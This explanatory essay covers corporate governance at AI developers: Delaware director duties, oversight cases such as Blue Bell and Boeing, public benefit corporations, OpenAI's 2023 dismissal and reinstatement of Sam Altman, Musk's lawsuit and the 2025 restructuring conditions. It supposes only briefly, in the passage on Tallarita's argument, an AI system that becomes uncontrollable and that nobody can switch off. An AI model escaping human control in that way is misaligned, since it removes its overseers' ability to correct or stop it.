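# Corporate governance of AI developers: boards, safety culture and commitments beyond the law

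## How companies are governed and what going beyond compliance means

Corporate governance is the system of rules and positions through which a company makes decisions and others can hold the decision-makers to account. It determines who appoints the people in charge, what duties they have and to whom, and who can remove or sue them. At the companies that build the most capable AI systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, managers and directors decide how long to test a model and whether to release it, mostly in private. California and the European Union now regulate some of these choices, but a handful of boards still have a great deal of discretion. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), slides for a law conference in Hamburg, argues from this discretion that company law is already AI law, which goes a little far given those regulations.

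Most of the law described below comes from Delaware, the state where a majority of large US companies are incorporated. OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are also incorporated there.

### Shareholders, directors and executives

Shareholders elect the board of directors, which is legally in charge of the company. The board appoints and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest commitments. Executives run the business from day to day and prepare nearly everything the directors read, so a board can be unaware of something it has full power to stop.

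In young companies, investors usually sit on the board. Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe the standard arrangement, in which a venture capital firm invests money in exchange for board seats and preferred shares that carry extra privileges. Together, such investors often hold most of the votes, and with control of the board they can influence who runs the company and whether to sell it. At NetScaler, a startup that Fan and Nguyen cite, a single venture firm ended up with 60% of the company and the founder with 3%.

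A shareholder's voting power can differ from their financial stake, however. Suppose a company has 100 shares, and its founder holds ten of them in a special class with ten votes each, while the other 90 carry one vote each. The founder would collect a tenth of any dividend but cast 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%. A listed company is a controlled company if one holder or group has more than half of the votes for directors. Its directors can resist that holder only as long as the holder tolerates it. A company can also give votes to people who have no financial stake, as Anthropic does.

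A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors typically choose their own successors, and their duty is to the organisation's stated purpose. If they abandon that purpose, a state attorney general is usually the one to sue them. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* rates the nonprofit form as strong protection for safety that limits access to capital. That limit is a serious problem for AI developers because training a leading model is so expensive. If a nonprofit raises money through a commercial subsidiary, its directors cannot easily ignore the new investors, even though they have no duty to serve them.

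### Fiduciary duty and the business judgment rule

Directors owe a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its owners, or for a charity's purpose. Care means informing themselves properly before they decide, and loyalty means acting in good faith for the company's benefit rather than their own. Akin Gump's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations* (2013) summarises the traditional view that directors of an ordinary corporation must maximise stockholder value.

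A board hardly ever breaks the law by giving up profit for the sake of safety, because of the business judgment rule. Under this rule, courts presume that directors acted on good information, in good faith and in the company's interest, and leave their decision alone unless a plaintiff can rebut one of those presumptions. If directors hold back a product for three months of testing to avoid lawsuits and bad publicity, courts will normally accept that reason, but they give the same deference to directors who rush the product out.

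The rule also covers decisions about people, and a board does not have to wait for the business to do badly before removing its chief executive. In a 2026 ruling from the Delaware Courts, the judge upheld three directors' decisions to suspend and then dismiss a chief executive, while accepting that the chief executive was a good operator. The directors had rationally concluded that the chief executive's longstanding resistance to board oversight, among other things, threatened the company.

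Directors owe their duties to the particular company they serve. Most shareholders in a large listed firm also own shares in hundreds of others, so a disaster that one firm caused across the economy could cost them far more than the firm ever earned them. A stockholder sued to make directors' duties reflect this and lost. The Delaware judge held that the duties are "firm-specific" and that the plaintiff had shown little more than that some academics and investor groups would prefer a different rule. This is awkward for anyone worried about catastrophic risk, because directors of an ordinary corporation must weigh harm to outsiders only to the extent that it costs the company.

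Enforcement is also difficult because the claim for a breach belongs to the company, and the board controls whether the company sues. Shareholders can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but they must first show that at least half of the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because those directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Any money recovered goes to the company, so people it has injured must rely on some other branch of law.

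### The duty of oversight

In many corporate disasters, the directors never made a decision that anyone could review, because nobody told them a decision was needed. Delaware law addresses this through the duty of oversight, often called the Caremark duty, which requires directors to set up a system for reporting serious risks to the board and to act on the warnings they receive.

The name comes from a health care company that was investigated for four years over allegations that its employees had broken federal and state law. Stockholders blamed the directors for not preventing the alleged violations. Allen (1996), in *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, accepted that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that information about legal compliance reaches them. But Allen also set a very high bar for liability, requiring a sustained or systematic failure of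 oversight, and called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Ten years later, in *Stone v. Ritter*, the Delaware Supreme Court gave the duty its present form. Directors breach it if they utterly fail to set up any reporting system or controls, or if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. In both situations, as Compliance Week reported, the plaintiff must show that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The bank in that case had paid $50 million after employees failed to comply with an anti-money-laundering law, but the suit failed because its board had put real resources into compliance. The court treated a breach as disloyalty, which matters because Delaware companies may excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for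 disloyalty.

For a long time, hardly any such lawsuits survived a motion to dismiss. One that did concerned Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream company whose 2015 listeria outbreak killed three people and forced it to recall all its products. According to the stockholder's complaint, inspectors had been finding hygiene failures at its plants since 2009, the company received ten positive tests for listeria in 2014 alone, and managers knew about the problems. The board's minutes for 2014 contain one reference to food safety, a report that an outside sanitation audit "went well". In *Marchand v. Barnhill*, the Delaware Supreme Court let the case proceed (Strine, 2019). Blue Bell's board had no food safety committee, no regular time set aside to discuss the subject and no rule that managers must report on it, although food safety was "mission critical" for a company that sells little besides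 ice cream. Strine wrote that directors have wide freedom to design an oversight system that suits their business, but they must try to put one in place.

Blue Bell's directors replied that the company had safety manuals, commissioned audits and underwent regular government inspection. In Strine's view, this showed at best that managers followed standard requirements "in a nominal way", not that the board exercised oversight. The ruling did not decide whether the directors were liable, because a court at that stage takes the facts alleged in the complaint as true. Bloomberg Law's *Cone of Uncertainty Weighs on Blue Bell Chancery Trial* (2025) reported in December 2025, eight years after the complaint, that the trial was still two months away.

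Boeing has faced two cases in the same court, with opposite results. In one, brought after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, stockholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for airplane safety, and that the audit committee had never mentioned the word "safety" in connection with the 737 MAX between its development and its grounding. A former director had said that the board "doesn't have any tools to oversee" safety. *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) found that the stockholders had adequately alleged both kinds of breach, a missing oversight system and an ignored warning. The parties settled for $237.5 million, paid to Boeing, and reforms that included a board committee for aerospace safety, at least three directors with relevant expertise, and separate people as chair and chief executive.

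In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing jet at 15,000 feet because workers had not put back four bolts. Stockholders sued again, and Zurn (2026), in *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, dismissed the case because directors who try to oversee safety and fail are not liable. By then the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years, and the board discussed safety at every meeting. The directors heard that workers were wrongly certifying manufacturing steps as complete, that the rate had stayed steady from 2021 through 2023, and that management's countermeasures had not yet produced meaningful improvement. But management was visibly working on the problem, so Zurn saw these reports as a sign of a functioning system.

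Fan and Nguyen want the law to require AI startups to have a board-level AI safety committee. Boeing's experience suggests that such a committee would make it much harder for directors to claim they didn't know about safety problems. It would also give them a strong defence if something still went wrong.

The 2026 opinion also gives the clearest recent explanation of why the duty covers lawbreaking better than lawful risk. Directors have no discretion to let their company break the law, so a court can ask whether they saw a violation and ignored it. But shareholders elect directors to decide how much risk to run in a lawful business, and a judge who reviews that choice after an accident will find it hard to set hindsight aside. Zurn quotes an earlier ruling that "legal, if risky" actions within management's discretion are not red flags, and treats Boeing's production targets as ordinary business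 decisions. However, a red flag can also be a sign that the company is heading for some other serious "corporate trauma". In a 2022 ruling, the court accepted that ignoring business risk might create liability in an extreme case, but noted that no Delaware court had yet found such a case.

Ordinary injury suits could narrow this gap. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* cites a March 2026 verdict in which a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive design that harmed a teenager. It argues that once juries start awarding damages for a design feature, the feature's danger becomes a legal exposure that a board cannot dismiss as business risk. This seems plausible for kinds of harm to users that have already reached court. Lawsuits help much less with a kind of accident that has not happened yet, which is what many people worried about advanced AI have in mind.

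### Public benefit corporations

Since 2013, Delaware has also allowed companies to be public benefit corporations (PBCs). Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a PBC is a for-profit company that names at least one public benefit in its charter. Its directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the named benefit. Anthropic became a PBC in 2021, and OpenAI's operating company became one in 2025.

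The statute does not set how much weight each of the three gets. A director who has no conflict of interest and is properly informed satisfies the duty unless the decision is one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve", which is a very forgiving test. Owning shares in the company does not by itself count as a conflict. Without a conflict, a failure to balance the three is not bad faith unless the company's charter makes it so.

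Few people can sue, either. Directors owe no duty under these provisions to the people affected or to the intended beneficiaries, so a user or a neighbour has no claim under them. Only stockholders holding at least 2% of the shares, individually or together, can enforce the balancing requirement. In an unlisted company worth $500 billion, that is a $10 billion stake. Once the company lists on a national exchange, the minimum falls to the lesser of 2% or $2 million worth of shares, and at the same valuation $2 million is 0.0004% of the company. Listing therefore greatly widens the group who could sue to defend the company's mission, though people tend to see it as a threat to that mission. Stockholders who sued would still have to win under the forgiving test.

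The company must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The board chooses the objectives and the standards for measuring them. Publication and outside certification are optional.

The public benefit corporation (PBC) form permits restraint much more than it requires it. A PBC's directors can openly give up profit to benefit people outside the company, without having to argue that the decision will benefit shareholders in the long run. This freedom is useful, particularly when a large investor objects. But directors who never give up profit are just as well protected legally, provided they can show that they considered doing so.

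### Compliance, and what lies beyond it

Compliance means doing what the law in force requires. Conduct goes beyond compliance when it reduces harm and no law in force requires it. A safety report that a company publishes voluntarily one year may be compulsory the next, so any claim that a company goes beyond compliance needs a date.

Some companies appear to go beyond what the law requires but actually do less. Symbolic compliance means adopting the offices, policies and paperwork that a rule calls for without changing what the organisation does, and from outside it can be indistinguishable from real compliance. The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied it in American employers' responses to civil rights law. An ethics officer who never sees a product before launch would be an example.

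Lynn Sharp Paine of Harvard Business School drew a related distinction, between compliance and integrity programmes, in *Managing for Organizational Integrity* (1994). Many American companies were then setting up compliance programmes, partly because federal sentencing guidelines of 1991 set lower fines for firms that had them. Paine described the typical compliance programme as the work of lawyers, meant to prevent criminal misconduct. It relies on training in the rules, less discretion for employees, audits and penalties, on the assumption that people respond mainly to material self-interest. An integrity programme keeps the audits and penalties but starts from standards the company has chosen for itself. Managers lead it and apply the standards to budgets, targets, promotions and other decisions that shape how people behave.

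Paine's best-known example is Sears, whose car repair shops were accused in 1992 of selling customers unnecessary work. Sears had given its staff sales quotas and commissions while business was poor. Paine saw no sign that senior management planned to defraud anyone. The pressure to sell was enough to cause the problem, and more rules would not have removed that pressure. An AI developer with a long safety policy would have the same problem if it tied bonuses to launch dates.

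Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton studied 14 pulp and paper mills to find out why a firm would do more than the law requires, and described the work in *Shades of Green* (2003) and related articles. The mills were in Australia, New Zealand, British Columbia and the US states of Washington and Georgia. All made a similar product with similar technology, and all had records of the pollutants they discharged. The researchers compared these records and interviewed people at the mills, looking at regulation, economic circumstances, outside pressure and managers' attitudes.

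Pollution had fallen greatly over about three decades, and the mills had become more alike. Regulation deserved much of the credit, especially for the most expensive changes of technology. Most mills had also gone beyond compliance in some way, sometimes just to keep a safety margin below the legal limit. But differences in regulation did not explain why some mills remained cleaner than others. The researchers gave more weight to management style, which they sorted into types ranging from "reluctant compliers" to "true believers", and to what they called the social licence, meaning the demands of neighbours, campaigners and customers that are risky for a mill to ignore whether or not they are legally binding.

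Fourteen mills is a small sample, and knowing a mill's record may make it easy to label its managers true believers. Even so, the study is useful evidence that voluntary restraint does not replace law, because these firms went a little further than demanding rules that already applied to all of their local competitors. The social licence also depended on people being able to see or smell what the mill was doing, whereas the neighbours of an AI company cannot see whether it cut a safety test short.

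### Safety culture

Nuclear engineers brought the term "safety culture" into wide use after the Chernobyl accident of 1986, when investigators concluded that faulty equipment and individual mistakes did not fully explain the accident. Safety culture means the shared habits that determine whether people in an organisation notice, report and act on danger. A company cannot create these habits by passing a resolution. Its own description of its culture is weak evidence, but some signs of that culture are observable.

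One sign of a company's safety culture is whether bad news reaches the directors intact. Blue Bell's directors heard about the good audit but not about the listeria. Another is whether people who raise a concern get an answer and are still at the company, in good standing, a year later. A third is whether junior staff have the authority to stop work and whether anybody has ever used it. A firm that takes its own warnings seriously will also sometimes miss a deadline because of them, as Boeing did when it delayed increases in production after finding defects. And the same problem should not keep appearing in reports until everyone is used to it, a drift that the sociologist Diane Vaughan named the normalisation of deviance.

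None of these signs is easy to interpret alone. Boeing set up a confidential reporting channel called Speak Up after the 737 MAX crashes, and its safety committee learned in December 2023 that employees had made fewer reports that year than the year before. That could mean fewer problems or less trust, and someone would have to ask employees to find out which.

### A lawful but risky release

Suppose a developer has finished a new model. No statute forbids its release, and the legal paperwork is in order. Early tests suggest that some vulnerable users may become dependent on it, but the results are ambiguous, and the safety team asks for four more weeks. A competitor is due to launch next week, and the chief executive wants to release the model now.

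In the pending lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a teenager who died by suicide allege that the company overrode its safety team's request for more time to test GPT-4o so that it could launch before a competitor. OpenAI denies responsibility for the death and has attributed it to misuse of the product.

Under the business judgment rule, the directors of the imaginary company may release the model or wait, and a court will respect either choice as long as they inform themselves and have no personal conflict. If the safety team's request never reaches them, the duty of oversight becomes relevant. For a company whose main product is an AI model, the model's safety is about as mission critical as food safety was to the ice cream maker Blue Bell, so the board needs a regular channel through which it could learn of such a request. If the directors do hear of it, discuss it for an hour,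 ask for extra monitoring and approve the launch, they have very probably done their duty, even if the safety team turns out to have been right.

The directors of a public benefit corporation would have to consider the vulnerable users for their own sake, not only because those users might sue, but they could still decide to launch. The directors of a controlling nonprofit must put its purpose first, so they could not justify the launch by investors' returns alone. They would have to believe that it served the mission, though many launches could plausibly serve a mission as broad as benefiting humanity.

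The company has already complied, since its paperwork is in order. Going beyond compliance would mean taking the four weeks, or releasing the model to a small group first, and accepting the lost revenue. No Delaware court would order the directors to do this or punish them for it. An integrity programme in Paine's sense would have influenced the decisions made months earlier about the launch date and whose bonus depended on it. A director could learn a good deal about the company's safety culture by asking the safety team, without the chief executive in the room, how many times it had made such a request before and what had happened.

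## OpenAI's board dismisses its chief executive, 2023

In November 2023 the directors of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had about as much legal freedom to put safety ahead of profit as any board in the industry. They dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday. By the following Tuesday night they had agreed to take him back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board.

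### A nonprofit above a company with capped returns

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit funded by donations. Donors had pledged $1 billion, but according to *Non-profit motives*, OpenAI says it received only about $130 million. OpenAI needed billions for computing power and staff, so in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary controlled by the nonprofit's board. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company. Investors and employees could own stakes in it, but the payout from each stake was capped, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit.

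OpenAI capped the returns of its first round of investors at 100 times what they put in. Someone who invested $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If their share of the profits came to $1.5 billion, the nonprofit would collect the other $500 million. A cap that high did very little to restrain ordinary commercial ambition. It mattered mainly if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, and became worth far more than a normal company.

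OpenAI expected to set lower multiples for later investors, but it also changed the rules so that the cap would rise by 20% a year from 2025, which would have doubled it roughly every four years. The October 2025 restructuring replaced the capped stakes with ordinary stock, as OpenAI explains in *Our structure*.

The rules on control were stricter. Investors and employees signed agreements that the company's duty to its mission statement, the OpenAI Charter, came first, even if they lost their whole stake as a result. Investors had no formal say in who sat on the board. Only a minority of directors could own stakes, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The board would also decide when OpenAI had reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's technology did not cover. Weiss (2026) describes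 OpenAI as one of the most prominent early examples of "Aligned Structuring", which divides control and cash flows in a way intended to put the public interest ahead of profit.

The nonprofit's board had eight directors in 2019, five of whom did not work for OpenAI. By November 2023 it had six, and the outsiders had lost their majority. The three outsiders were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, who worked at a Georgetown University research centre. The other three were Altman; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who chaired the board; and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. Removing Altman took a majority, so the outsiders needed the vote of either Brockman or Sutskever.

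### 17 to 21 November 2023

With Sutskever's vote, the four directors dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November, on a video call that did not include Brockman. They also removed Brockman as chair. He was meant to stay on as president but quit the same day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. According to Brockman, she was the only manager who knew beforehand. The public statement from OpenAI (2023) gave one reason for the dismissal, that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but no examples.

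Fan and Nguyen recount that by Saturday, sources were telling reporters the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. On Sunday the directors instead replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, former chief executive of the streaming service Twitch.

On Monday Microsoft, which had invested $10 billion in OpenAI earlier that year, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI lab there. The same day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees, about 96%, signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* gives the count as 700 of 770, or 91%. The signatories, who included Sutskever, told the directors that Microsoft had assured them of a job for everyone who wanted one.

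Many of these employees had a lot of money at stake. OpenAI was preparing a tender offer, in which an outside investor would buy shares from staff, who had had few earlier chances to sell. Altman had been close to completing it, according to a commentary in Fortune (2023). *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, reports that after the dismissal, investors began pulling out of such deals and considered valuing OpenAI's equity at zero. The sale closed in February 2024 at a price that valued the company at $80 billion, up from $29 billion the year before.

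Late on Tuesday 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Brockman also came back. Bret Taylor, a former chair of Twitter whom the employees had requested by name in their letter, chaired the new board. Its other members were the former US Treasury Secretary Larry Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the four old directors to keep his seat. The old directors did win a concession in the negotiation, because neither Altman nor Brockman received a seat on the new board, although Altman regained his later.

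### The reasons given since

The fullest account of the directors' reasons came out in the spring of 2026, when Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI went to trial. Toner testified that there had been "no one single cause" but a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty, candour and resistance to board oversight (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). She had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things" (courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). McCauley also said in her deposition, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," as Piedmont Exedra reported.

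Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board in 2023 that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Murati also testified that Altman had pitted executives against each other and undermined her in her job. Altman disputed the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest, telling the jury, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

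Toner and McCauley lost their board seats over the dismissal, so they have an interest in justifying it. Sutskever's and Murati's accounts are harder to discount as self-interested, because both supported Altman's return and still described the same conduct. However, both have since founded competing companies.

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Its review, completed in 2024, found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concerns about AI safety, had prompted the dismissal (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). Shivon Zilis, a former director whom Musk's side called as a witness, complained in court that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

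Fried and Reiter nevertheless describe the dismissal as apparently due in part to safety. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a board that exists to make sure AI is safe has to rely on what the chief executive tells it. If the directors cannot believe him, they have a safety problem even when no particular product worries them. Musk's lawyers alleged, for instance, that Altman had released the GPT-4 Turbo model without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid as an expert witness, testified that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. The jury made no finding on the allegation.

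The directors' legal position looks strong, judging by the 2026 Delaware ruling on a chief executive who resisted oversight. The threat of mass resignation reversed the decision at OpenAI, and no court was involved.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk helped found and fund OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a competitor, xAI. In 2024 he sued, claiming that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit into a commercial business. He wanted Altman removed and money paid to OpenAI's charitable arm. OpenAI called the allegations sour grapes, meant to slow its growth and help xAI. Its lawyers argued that Musk's donations were unconditional and that OpenAI had needed to restructure to compete with Google DeepMind.

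On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-member advisory jury in Oakland decided unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. The jurors therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its mission or, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. The trial produced a good deal of sworn testimony about how the nonprofit's board had worked, but no ruling on it.

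Musk announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, and complained that the jury had only considered when the alleged theft happened (The Decoder, 2026). The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult, because the timing was a question of fact and there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's answer (Fortune, 2026). The dismissal still stood in late November 2026. By then the two sides were preparing for a trial in Texas in March 2027 over a claim by Musk's companies, unrelated to the nonprofit's mission, that OpenAI conspired with Apple to monopolise the chatbot market (凤凰网, *OpenAI与马斯克年内第二次庭审交锋*, 2026).

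### Tallarita's argument for public regulation

Two weeks after Altman's return, Roberto Tallarita, a corporate governance scholar at Harvard, argued in the *Harvard Business Review* that the episode showed the limits of what any company's own rules can do about dangerous AI. Matteo Gatti summarised the argument in 2024 for Jotwell, an online journal where law professors review one another's work.

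The argument is roughly that ordinary corporate governance will let profit override safety when the potential profits are as large as they are in AI. A company can rewrite its governance to resist this, as OpenAI did, but people who control the things it needs can get around the new rules. A company that closed this gap would find it much harder to raise money than competitors with vaguer commitments. Even perfect rules would not help against an AI system that nobody could switch off. So governments will have to step in with "extraordinary legal controls" like those on nuclear proliferation.

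The premise about profit fits these events only loosely. Investors had no votes, and the directors dismissed Altman during a share sale that both investors and staff wanted, so the rules did limit investors' formal power. Nearly all the staff had a financial reason to sign the letter, but some clearly had other reasons. Sutskever said he changed sides to keep the company from being destroyed. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury that she supported Altman's return because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

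The premise about getting around the rules holds up much better, and it doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Tallarita applied it to talent, arguing that Microsoft could in effect have bought OpenAI without paying its shareholders by hiring Altman and his team. *Amoral Drift* adds computing power, and uses the word "superstakeholders" for employees and suppliers who have a large stake in future profits and whom the company cannot replace. Altman had told an interviewer that OpenAI's work would be "effectively paralyzed" if Microsoft cut it off from its servers, but in the event a job offer was enough. The staff were decisive, and money seems to have mattered mostly through its effect on them, because their share sale was falling apart.

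In principle, the directors could have held firm and risked the employees leaving. *Not for Private Gain*, a 2025 open letter from legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and others, points out that although OpenAI is trying to build AGI, doing so is not its mission. The letter quotes a charitable purpose of ensuring that AGI benefits humanity, which a board could in theory serve by letting the company collapse. But the power to shut a company down is of little use if its staff can continue the same work elsewhere. If OpenAI's staff had done so at Microsoft, the nonprofit would have lost all control over the work and gained nothing for safety.

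The evidence is mixed on whether investors will fund a company whose rules really restrain it. Microsoft put $10 billion into OpenAI under the old structure, and the venture capital firm Thrive Capital bought shares at the $80 billion valuation only three months after the directors had nearly wiped investors out. Investors may tolerate such rules better than Tallarita expects, or they may have concluded from the events of November that the rules would not hold. OpenAI later said that donations and capped profits could not cover the enormous cost of developing AGI, and it removed the cap, which supports Tallarita's view.

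The events of November 2023 did not test the premise about uncontrollable AI. That premise comes from the theory of incomplete contracts, which starts from the fact that no contract can foresee everything, so it matters a great deal who has the right to decide when something unexpected happens. In a company, this is usually the board. Board Agenda reported Tallarita's worry that by the time an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a board to "pull the plug". This seems right, but it would also be too late for a regulator. If the premise supports public regulation, it supports regulation that applies before anyone builds such a system.

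The conclusion also depends on governments doing better than boards, and they might not. A commentary on the Musk trial in Fortune (2026) argued that Congress and the executive branch cannot write laws fast enough, and that companies are drafting the real rules of AI in the meantime. Still, a law can apply to every company in a country. OpenAI's staff could escape the nonprofit's control by moving to Microsoft because that control extended only to OpenAI. A statute would have covered both companies, and the staff would have had to leave the country to escape it.

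Tallarita thinks companies should keep working on governance in the meantime. He suggests that they look for ways to make safety profitable and appoint directors who see the risks differently from the developers. *Amoral Drift* proposes paying employees partly in share awards that shrink if the company misses safety goals. As the chapter concedes, such goals are hard to measure, and an award that pays out after three years will not make anyone worry about a danger decades away.

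### Whether the board simply handled it badly

Many observers at the time thought that the directors had a workable structure and botched the execution. Governance experts who spoke to Fortune (2023) were astonished that the chair of the board knew nothing about the decision, and criticised the Friday afternoon announcement as clumsy. The business school IMD published a commentary saying that the board had bungled the governance and that AI safety was the clear loser. Murati, who had herself complained about Altman, testified that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted" and had not been transparent about the dismissal.

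The directors had Sutskever's memo and complaints from senior managers, but they gave the staff one vague sentence. McCauley testified that the directors were meanwhile hearing that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". The directors had also chosen an interim chief executive who soon wanted Altman back. With more preparation, they could have found a successor committed to the decision, shown employees some of the evidence, and waited until the share sale had closed.

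Any manager or investor the directors consulted before the vote might have told Altman, who could then have organised his defence. Executives who will criticise their boss in a confidential memo may also refuse to do so in front of the whole company. A better explanation of the dismissal would not have changed what the employees' shares were worth with Altman in charge.

Fried and Reiter also blame the structure, but for almost the opposite reason from Tallarita. They think it gave the directors too much independence. Directors who answer to nobody and have no stake in the outcome may do too little for the mission, but they may also do too much and harm both the investors and the mission. Fried and Reiter argue that OpenAI may well have ended up less safe, since the researchers reportedly most concerned with safety eventually left. Their other example is the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's,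 whose independent directors tried in 2021 to end sales by its Israeli licensee. The parent company, Unilever, responded by giving the licensee everything it needed to continue selling forever. Fried and Reiter therefore prefer an arrangement like Anthropic's, in which a large enough majority of stockholders can remove the mission's guardians. This would probably prevent another such crisis, but largely by making the guardians more cautious about opposing investors, and two companies are little evidence for a general rule.

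A single episode cannot show whether a well-prepared board would have won. But even critics of how the board carried out the dismissal assume that it needed the staff's support, and nothing in OpenAI's structure helped the directors get it.

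## The conditions two attorneys general set for OpenAI, 2025

A year after Sam Altman's return, OpenAI proposed to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Attorneys general Kathy Jennings of Delaware and Rob Bonta of California pressed the company to change its plan. In October 2025 both agreed not to oppose a revised version. In return, OpenAI accepted about 20 conditions, including one that lets a committee of the nonprofit's board halt the release of a model.

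### Why state officials had a say

State attorneys general enforce a charity's purpose on behalf of the people it exists to help. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity". Delaware Attorney General Kathy Jennings had authority because OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's authority came from a state statute that also covers out-of-state charities if they do business or hold assets in California.

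The nonprofit stood to lose its control of the company and its right to all profits above the investors' caps. It had pledged that its assets were "irrevocably dedicated" to its purpose, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. A charity may exchange such assets for others only on fair terms. Jennings opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis & Company to advise on the finances. She also wanted the safety mission to come before investors' returns and the nonprofit to stay in control.

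### What OpenAI first proposed

Under OpenAI's plan of December 2024, a new public benefit corporation (PBC) would have run the whole business, and the nonprofit would have done charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. The nonprofit would have had no more power over the company than any other minority shareholder. Its stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, which Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025) puts at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation. Attorneys general supervise charities rather than PBCs, so they would also have lost nearly all their power over OpenAI's operations.

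In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned Bonta to protect the charity's assets. On 5 May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), sent to Bonta ten days later, said the petition contained "serious misconceptions" about the company's charitable focus and commitment to its founding principles.

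Eyes on OpenAI, a coalition of more than 60 California nonprofits, wanted a different remedy. It asked the attorneys general to make OpenAI transfer its charitable assets to an independent organisation. Its model was Blue Cross of California, a health insurer that started as a nonprofit and later gave more than $3 billion in stock to two foundations. Such a transfer would have created a charity with no ties to Altman, but the charity would probably have had very little say over OpenAI's models. The attorneys general preferred to keep the nonprofit in control, an arrangement that carries conflicts of interest.

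### What the nonprofit received

The nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new company, OpenAI Group PBC, a stake then worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, according to OpenAI, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. The Foundation gave up its claim to profits above the caps. It received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

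Not For Private Gain, a campaign by legal advocates and former OpenAI employees, worries that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to prefer speed to caution. The Foundation's ordinary shares do too, since a long delay to an important model would presumably lower their value. In March 2026 OpenAI raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. Not For Private Gain (2026) estimates that, if OpenAI issued new shares for the whole amount, the Foundation's stake shrank to about 22% but rose in value to roughly $190 billion.

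### The terms

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) lists OpenAI's promises to California. Delaware's statement of no objection contains nearly the same list, without the clauses about keeping OpenAI's headquarters and charitable assets in California.

As long as the Foundation keeps its special shares, called Class N, it alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. The company also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its stated mission, sell material assets or create most kinds of new shares that can vote for directors.

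Other shareholders can remove directors too, by a two-thirds vote, but no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If each share carries one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against the removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Outside investors could therefore remove a director they considered too cautious, but the Foundation would choose the replacement and might pick someone just as cautious.

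OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues and to ignore stockholders' financial interests, which directors of other public benefit corporations must weigh. A director voting on whether to delay a model for more testing therefore may not consider the lost revenue.

The same director could still argue that a delay would harm humanity by letting a less careful competitor get ahead. A director whose real concern was revenue could make the same argument, so a breach would be very hard to prove. OpenAI has also not published its definition of a safety and security issue. Not For Private Gain criticizes the rule for not explicitly covering other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

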